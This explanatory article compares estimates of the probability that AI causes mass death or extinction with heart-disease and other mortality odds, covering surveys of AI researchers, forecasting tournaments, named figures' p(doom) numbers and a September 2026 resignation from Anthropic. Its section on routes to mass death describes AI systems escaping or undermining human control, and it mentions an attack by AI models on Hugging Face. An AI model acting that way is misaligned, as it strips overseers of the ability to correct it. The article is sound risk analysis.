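# Estimates of the chance that AI causes mass death: how they compare with heart disease and cancer, and why they vary

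## What is being estimated

Researchers, forecasters, company heads and members of the public have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill people on a very large scale. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. The estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put his at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, at below 0.01%, and the investor Marc Andreessen at zero.

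Estimates for ordinary causes of death do not vary this much. The National Safety Council's *Your odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose* gives an American's lifetime chance of dying of heart disease as about 1 in 6, and no informed person would put it at 1 in 10,000 or at 99%.

Estimates for AI vary partly because people disagree about the technology, and partly because they are estimating different events, over different periods, under different assumptions. Grey and Segerie point out that many experts give no timeframe, and that "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or disempowerment, which is humanity's permanent and severe loss of control over its own future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that does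 not specify how many people would die, if any.

### The events

Formal studies define the event more clearly because they have to write it down. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, held in May and June 2026, of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (generalists whom organisers pick for their record of accurate short-range predictions). One question covered the smallest event considered here, which is any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

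The next event in size is a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with generalist forecasters, to estimate the yearly risk of such an epidemic, whether or not AI plays a part in it. The study focuses on how much that risk rises once AI can do certain things.

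*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. The 272 experts judged how likely each of 24 AI risks was to have "catastrophic" outcomes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, explains that a catastrophic outcome could be, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

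*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that covered both human extinction and the death of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute used the 10% threshold again in 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, combined two outcomes in one question: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

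| Event | Who asked | Period covered | Could it happen with no deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage, from an AI-driven event | Forecasting Research Institute | To the end of 2050 | Yes, through damage alone |
| More than 100,000 deaths in a human-caused epidemic, with or without AI | Williams and colleagues | The single year 2028 | No |
| More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable intangible harm | MIT | 2025 to 2030 | Yes, through damage or intangible harm |
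| Death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years | Karger and colleagues; Forecasting Research Institute | Various, up to 2100 | No |
| Extinction | Karger and colleagues | Various, up to 2100 | No |
| Extinction or disempowerment | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | No limit in one version, 100 years in another | Yes, through disempowerment |

Half of these events can happen without anyone dying. Two of the studies also share a damage threshold of $100 billion, but one counts events that cause either that much damage or 50 deaths, and the other counts events that cause either that much damage or 1 million deaths. A cyberattack that did $150 billion in damage and killed nobody would count as a "major harm event" in the first and as a "catastrophe" in the second. So we may learn rather little about deaths from a high probability of "catastrophic outcomes" in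 the Delphi study.

The 10% threshold means more than 800 million deaths at today's population. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* says it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, according to Grey and Segerie, or roughly 3% to 6% of the people then alive. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for risks that *affect* about 10% of humanity, and their examples include mass unemployment. The same word and percentage can therefore refer to mass unemployment or to the death of a tenth of humanity.

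Extinction includes the death of more than 10% of the population, so a person's estimate for extinction cannot coherently be higher than their estimate for a death toll above 10% with the same cause and deadline. (The exception is an extinction so slow that less than a tenth of the population dies in every five-year period.) Disempowerment falls outside this ordering because people might lose control of their future and go on living, perhaps in comfort. Anyone who answers 5% to the combined question about extinction or disempowerment is giving extinction a chance of at most 5%, but that answer does not show their estimate for extinction alone.

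### Three routes to mass death

The events above say how bad the outcome is. They mostly leave open how it comes about, and there are broadly three routes.

In an accident or system failure, nobody intends harm and the AI system has no harmful goal. It makes a mistake in a place where mistakes can kill, such as a power grid or a hospital. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, lists fabricated information, flawed computer code and misleading medical advice among the failures that already occur. It adds that AI agents, which take actions on their own, increase the risk because people have fewer chances to step in. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, covers only this kind of event. It requires 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it too could resolve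 "yes" without any deaths.

In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm, and the AI may work exactly as its makers designed it. Biological weapons are the usual example, because expert help, which AI might provide, has been one of the things would-be attackers lack. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are another example.

Most talk of extinction from AI concerns loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It would require systems that are able to undermine human control, that tend to do so, and that are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all of this. Some expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would detect the behaviour in time, while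 others find even extinction plausible.

Losing control of AI would also not necessarily cause mass death. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment (methods for making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). He added that in that case "most people could die". He expects the loss of control but describes mass death only as a possibility, and a single p(doom) figure does not separate the two.

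The routes overlap in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a person might instruct an AI system to escape human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Grey and Segerie instead treat accidents as something that makes every other risk worse, and they list "systemic" causes separately, in which AI gradually weakens human institutions without any one system or person being to blame. They also say that most real risks will combine several causes.

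Most survey questions also combine different ways AI could cause mass death. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about events with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often expected them to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. The first is an accident and the second is usually misuse, but a single probability covers both. The survey of AI researchers asked about "future AI advances" in general in one version and only about human inability to control advanced AI in another. Two people who both say 5% may be thinking of entirely different events, such as an engineered virus and a machine takeover. Better screening of DNA orders should lower the first person's estimate but might not change the second's.

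### Reading the probabilities

Even with the event and the route fixed, a percentage needs several more pieces of information before anyone can compare it with another.

One difference between estimates is the deadline. If an engineer gives a dam a 1% chance of failing in any one year, and that chance stays the same, the probability of a failure within *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% over ten years, 39% over fifty and 63% over a century. The same view of the risk therefore gives different figures for different deadlines. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Hinton's 10% to 20%, as Axios reports it, has no deadline, so the two figures may be further apart than they look. The dam formula can't convert one into the other because it assumes a constant yearly risk, and many AI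 leaders and researchers expect the danger to grow with the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas.

Other estimates are conditional, meaning that they assume something else happens. Suppose an exporter sees a 20% chance of a dock strike. With a strike, the chance that the cargo arrives late is 30%, and without one it is 1%. The overall chance is then

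0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 1% = 6.8%.

Quoting the 30% without mentioning the strike would overstate the exporter's worry more than fourfold. The Delphi panel's figures assume "business as usual", in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the 10%-of-the-population event under slow and rapid AI progress, and the median expert's probability for 2050 was five times as high in the rapid case. Combining the two figures into an overall estimate would also require a probability for each kind of progress.

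Some estimates assume a condition that is later met. The biologists and biosecurity specialists in the epidemic study estimated a higher risk if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, which most did not expect before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that an OpenAI model had reached that level by April 2025, which made the higher estimate the more relevant one from then on.

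A group's estimate also depends on how someone summarizes the answers. Suppose five colleagues answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%. The mean, or ordinary average, is 19.6%, and nearly all of it comes from one person. Both are valid, but the median shows where the middle of the group stands, while the mean reflects the size of every answer, including extreme ones. Answers about AI are lopsided in the same way. In the survey of AI researchers, the mean was about three times the median, so a journalist could accurately report either figure.

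The risk of dying from a disease can be given as an annual death rate or a lifetime risk. In a town of 100,000 people where 50 die of some illness each year, the annual death rate is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If people there live 80 years on average, the lifetime risk, the chance that a person eventually dies of that illness, is roughly 80 times as large, or 1 in 25. The National Safety Council's *Odds of Dying* uses the same arithmetic for the United States, where an accidental opioid overdose killed 1 in 6,657 people in 2024. Dividing 6,657 by a life expectancy of 79.0 years gives lifetime odds of 1 in 84. The lifetime figure holds only if death rates stay as they were in 2024, and the Council warns that both figures are averages over the whole population, so they may not fit any particular person. A ten-year AI estimate covers a shorter period than a lifetime risk of heart disease and a longer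 one than an annual death rate, so comparing it directly with either would mix time spans.

The last distinction, between a measured rate and a judgement, is the one that most separates AI from heart disease. A hospital that records 200 infections in 10,000 operations has an infection rate of 2%. Anyone can recount the records, and next year's operations will show whether the rate holds. A surgeon planning an operation that nobody has ever performed may also give a risk of 2%. That figure may be a good judgement, based on experience with similar procedures, but there are no past cases to count. The odds of dying of heart disease are calculated from recorded deaths, whereas every estimate of an AI catastrophe is a judgement like the surgeon's. Hinton said of such estimates, including his own, that people are "just giving you their gut feeling". Grey and Segerie find no standard method for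 calculating a p(doom).

Judgements of this kind can still be careful and backed by reasons, but sharing reasons does not always lead people to agree. In the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues had specialists and superforecasters argue over their probabilities for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's estimates much. Listeners also do not always recognise that a number is a judgement. Axios observes that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. An airline passenger who heard the same number from the aircraft's maker would take it as a failure rate and get off the plane.

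## What AI researchers and technologists say

Journalists reporting what AI researchers think about extinction are usually quoting one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Katja Grace led each round. People mostly cite the 2023 round, the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace and her colleagues survey people who published in the previous year at leading AI conferences and journals, rather than picking experts by reputation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that for the 2023 round they collected about 21,800 names from six such venues and found 18,459 working e-mail addresses. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the authors at two conferences, and 738 replied, or 17%. The 2016 round went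 to 1,634 authors, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI and human survival.

The team described the topic in the 2023 invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong views on risk would have less reason to opt in or out. The team first offered $50 to a small group, which replied much more often than an unpaid group, and then offered $50 to everyone.

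Nearly every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the general one, the team told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The team defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question was about extinction or disempowerment. In 2023 the team randomly assigned each person one of three wordings of it, and 1,321 people got the plainest, which has no deadline and does not specify how AI would cause the outcome.

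The median answer to the plain wording was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The other two wordings had medians of 5% and 10%. The table compares the three rounds.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median for an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median for extinction or disempowerment, plain wording | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
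| Mean for extinction or disempowerment, plain wording | Not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was launched, researchers moved their estimated date for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier, but their estimates for extinction or disempowerment hardly changed. Both can be true because the plain wording of the question sets no deadline, and a technology can arrive sooner without becoming more dangerous. On the general question, researchers became a little less worried. The mean probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The wider choice of venues in 2023 probably does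 not explain this drop, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found very similar opinions among authors from the two original conferences and in the full sample.

The clearest change since 2016 is that optimism has fallen. The median estimate for the chance of an extremely good outcome had halved by 2022, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5% throughout.

### Why the mean is three times the median

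Half of the people who answered the plain wording said 5% or less, but the mean was 16.2%. That half contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

With the answers ranked from lowest to highest, the interquartile range, which is the gap between the answer a quarter of the way up and the answer three quarters of the way up, was 19 percentage points. The lower answer cannot be above the median of 5%, so the upper one is between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of the researchers therefore thought there was roughly a one-in-five chance or more that AI would end or permanently disempower humanity.

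Answers also bunch at round numbers. In the plain wording, 47% of respondents said 10% or more and at least half said 5% or less, so at most 3% gave an answer in between. This makes the median fragile, because it would have doubled if about one respondent in thirty had said 10% instead of 5%.

A large group of researchers considers the risk small or negligible, a smaller group considers it very serious, and few hold a view near the mean of 16%, so neither 5% nor 16% is a consensus. Individual researchers are also often unsure whether the outcome will be very good or very bad. On the general question, 64% gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half put at least 5% on the extremely bad one.

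Secondary accounts often omit these details. Grey and Segerie write that AI researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The mean is correct for the version of the question with a 100-year limit, but the median was 5%, and the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

That last omission matters for estimates of deaths. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace says it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because a number of respondents wrote in other risks and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about other things. The researchers' answers on specific scenarios fit with this only loosely. In those answers, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and that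 scenario ranked above a catastrophe from a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. But the team asked how much concern each scenario deserved, not how likely it was.

### Who answered, and who did not

The response rate was 15%, so the figures could be too high if worried researchers replied more often than others. Grace doubts that this happened on a large scale, for several reasons. The best is that respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and such people are unlikely to have taken part in order to raise the alarm. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit when they reached the extinction questions.

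The team also looked up details of people who did not reply. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average author and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the authors. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to reply, but those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from this group would have raised the estimates.

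These checks are convincing for the median but weaker for the mean, which depends heavily on the top quarter of answers. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably replied more often than others, and respondents who had thought more about the issue gave somewhat higher figures. If, for example, a tenth of respondents averaged 40%, they would account for 4 of the mean's 16 percentage points.

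Funding is another possible source of bias. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and both also support work on AI risk. Grace replies that such surveys have been easy to fund, and that she paid much of the money she raised to respondents in order to reduce bias.

More basically, publishing papers on AI doesn't make anyone a good forecaster. The same researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, though the two sound nearly the same. Grace thinks the survey answers refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, but she does not treat them as reliable forecasts.

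*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* summarises other teams' surveys of similar groups. In 2019, 524 researchers who had published at the same two conferences gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That question is closer to asking about mass death than most, but someone who calls an outcome plausible could think its probability is 1% or 50%. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. These surveys suggest that serious worry is common among researchers, though in most of them it is a minority view.

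All of this is now at least three years old. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that by 2025 AI systems could win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than ten years ahead of an earlier forecast. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Three months later she described them as "coming soon", but as of May 2026 the AI Impacts blog listed no post with the results.

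Other researchers have therefore kept using the 2023 answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) gave 241 language models the plain wording of the question and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023. It is unclear whether researchers have become more worried since 2023. Their estimates barely changed between 2022 and 2023, but AI has advanced a lot since then.

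### AI safety leaders in 2026

People who work on these risks professionally give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) surveyed the people due to attend, most of them leaders or prominent thinkers in that field and in AI safety. The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

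The lowest answer was 5%, the same figure the typical researcher gave in 2023. The highest was 95%, the middle half of answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The mean is only about a third higher than the median because hardly anyone in this group gave a very low figure.

The organisers asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause and did not mention AI. Most of the group presumably had AI in mind, but one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% is strictly an estimate for all causes together.

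It is also not an estimate of deaths. One respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Others disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not count a future in which present-day humans were gone but human preferences still had a major influence. Another wondered how much control most people have over their lives today.

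Estimating deaths from a loss of control requires more than the chance that it happens. It also requires an estimate of how many people would die as a result, which few people have published. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die, averaged across all the ways it might go, and that the chance of extinction over the following 300 years would be about 25%. Under those guesses, a 20% chance of takeover would mean a 5% chance of extinction by that route and a 10% chance that the average person would be killed.

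The gap between safety leaders and other researchers has two obvious explanations. One is that people who think the risk is high are more likely to go into AI safety, so a survey of its leaders will find high estimates whether or not those estimates are right. The invitations and the request to publish answers narrowed the group further. The other explanation is that safety leaders have spent far longer on the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many skilled machine learning researchers have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

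Both explanations are probably partly true, and the surveys can't show how much each one matters. To find out, someone would have to ask a random group of researchers to study the arguments for a few months, then see how their estimates changed.

### Named individuals

The best-known figures come from individuals, usually in interviews. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that p(doom) typically means the probability of human extinction within this century, but few of the best-known figures are that specific.

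Most of these estimates are also quoted second-hand. Grey and Segerie took theirs from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, among other sources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also uses Wikipedia's list, and describes it as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Wikipedia defines p(doom) more broadly, as "existentially catastrophic outcomes", so someone copying a figure for these broader outcomes can end up presenting it as a figure for extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes some people's exact words.

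| Person | Figure | Event, as reported | Deadline, as reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% or 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | None | Grey and Segerie; Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Above 95% | "Doom", undefined | None | Grey and Segerie |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% (in 2023) | "it turns out catastrophic" | None | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
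| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | About 20%, or 10% to 30% | "Doom", undefined | None | Axios; Grey and Segerie |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25%; 25% (in 2025) | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization"; things go "really, really badly" | None | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*; Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel Prize winner | 10% to 20%, or 50% | Extinction | None | Axios; *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
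| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Below 0.01% | "Doom", undefined | None | Grey and Segerie |

None of these reports includes a deadline, and only Hinton's figure refers to an event that necessarily involves deaths. Even for Hinton, the sources give different numbers. He appears to consider extinction fairly unlikely in one list and about as likely as not in the other.

Yampolskiy's figure for the chance of doom is 99.9% in one version and 99.99% in the other, which leaves a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding it. This close to 100%, the decimals probably reflect how sure he is more than they reflect a calculation.

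The title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, helps explain his position. "It" is superintelligence, so the claim is conditional. A reader who fully agreed could still have a low p(doom) if they expected governments to stop anyone from building it. Anyone who gives an unconditional figure above 95% is also assuming that someone will build it.

LeCun's low figure also calls for caution. Axios reports that he called any guess a wild one and said doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Readers can turn that comparison into a number only if they already have a probability of nuclear war in mind, and the sources do not explain how it relates to the 0.01%.

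Some prominent people warn strongly about AI without giving a number. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but the greatest threat could still be an unlikely one.

Nearly everyone on Grey and Segerie's list puts the chance at 10% or higher, and the middle estimate is around 20%. Among the researchers who answered the plain wording in 2023, slightly fewer than half put it at 10% or higher. Such a list shouldn't be treated as a poll, because people get onto it by being famous and having stated a number, and someone who finds the question silly has little reason to state one. The individual figures do show serious concern at the very top of the field, among people who helped to invent the technology and people who run the companies that sell it.

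### The resignation of September 2026

For years these figures circulated mainly among people who follow AI closely, until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that can improve itself, and said he was leaving the field.

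*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers inside the companies can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

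Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger says "we" believe that AI *could* kill everyone, which is a claim about possibility, but he gives the number as his own estimate. It is one of the most specific estimates from anyone in his position, because it has a deadline and refers to the death of every human. In the 2023 survey, researchers who considered the next 100 years gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Hubinger's figure is at least twice that, although it covers a narrower event and a tenth of the time.

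Hubinger's estimate was about future AI systems. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence that might emerge from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Some coverage changed the estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, gave it as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger said more than 10%, and his quoted words don't include that condition.

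The posts spread quickly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story from 10 September, reported that 100 million people had seen them. Three days later, paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reported 169 million views, 28 times as many as an earlier well-known resignation from OpenAI had drawn. By then, paddo reports, Amodei had also responded, writing that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and publishing a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

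People read Hubinger's post very differently. Stanciuc took it as an honest warning from a serving executive who had described the state of his own work, on the record and unprompted. On this reading, Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but not about what to do. Both believe that no company can stop alone without giving the lead to whoever is least worried, and Hubinger considers that a good enough reason to stay.

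According to Axios, many others saw either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. The suspicion of marketing is not absurd, because talk of a technology that could end the world might persuade investors that it is powerful. But Hubinger also said that his employer had no plan for controlling that technology, which could put investors off.

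The theory that he blundered is more plausible, at least as a description of the effect. It explains little about what he believes, because the opinion was not new. Amodei had given his own estimate of 25% a year earlier, and Hinton had been giving figures in the same range, but most of the public had not heard them. The 10% figure could also be right or wrong whatever his motives were.

Security specialists instead argued that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic, Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Coxon had pointed to one of those incidents, the recent attack by AI models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing such models. TMTPost reports that he described it as a warning that should push AI companies to coordinate, though he thought a global race might still be hard to avoid.

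## What forecasting and expert panels predict

Members of forecasting panels write down the reasons for their numbers, read each other's reasons, and can then revise. The organisers try to define each event precisely enough that a stranger could later decide whether it had happened. This process takes longer than the 2023 survey, in which AI researchers answered once without seeing anyone else's answers, or the interviews that produced most of the well-known individual estimates.

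Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that his team spent about six months on definitions before its 2022 tournament. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone, so the team gave participants about three pages on what counted as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Extinction, for instance, meant a world population below 5,000.

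Written reasons let other panel members spot a mistake or a missing fact, and they show readers what an estimate depends on. Members may get to revise their forecasts within weeks or after most of a year. The MIT Delphi panel had three rounds, a month apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) makes new forecasts every month and returns to some questions much later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP's eighth wave as the first to update a question from the summer of 2025.

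The resulting percentages are still judgements, but when two members of a well-run panel disagree, they are at least disagreeing about the same event.

### Extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT was released. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other possible threats to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and finally each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

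Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the following medians.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

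The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by then is eight times as high. For 2030 the ratios are much larger, at 35 for the death of a tenth of humanity and 200 for extinction, because the superforecasters considered such an early disaster extremely unlikely. Their median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million.

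Both groups thought AI was far more likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity than to kill everyone. The experts' median probability for extinction by 2100 is a quarter of their median for the first outcome, and the superforecasters' is less than a fifth of theirs. These ratios are only a rough guide to what any individual believed, but most participants evidently had in mind disasters that many people would survive.

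Most of the 80 experts worked on other threats, so the expert figures for AI come from only about 30 people. If a few of them had answered differently, the median could have moved noticeably. The superforecasters' figures come from 88 people.

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. But they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also gives medians for all causes combined. Experts from all fields gave a 20% chance that a tenth of humanity would be killed by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction by then, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

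Experts don't give higher numbers than superforecasters for every frightening risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004% by 2100. Asteroids have left a record that scientists can use to estimate how often large ones hit the Earth, and with that record available the two groups hardly differed.

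After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. Even with this assumption, the superforecasters' median was half the experts' original 2%, so doubts about whether such AI would arrive can explain only part of the gap.

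Long-range forecasts can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for correctly predicting the answers of the other experts and superforecasters. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports that among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. Among the top fifth of superforecasters it was 1.82%.

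This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are better. The top fifth of AI experts was five people. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and they belong to a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Being good at guessing colleagues' forecasts for 2100 may have little to do with how accurate one's own are.

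### Four months of argument

At the start, the median private forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve.

The two groups' estimates converged somewhat because the experts lowered theirs. The superforecasters moved slightly further away from the experts' starting position. Karger doubts that persuasion explains the whole change, because events outside the tournament might also have made the experts less worried. Across all the questions, he called persuasion "largely a wash".

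Some of the exchanges were unproductive. Karger recalls that one expert based a forecast on the published estimates of Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In other threads, participants changed their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

Participants who commented on the Institute's announcement partly blamed the format. They had argued in written comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details were forgotten. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which meant that many people whose arguments might have changed minds had left.

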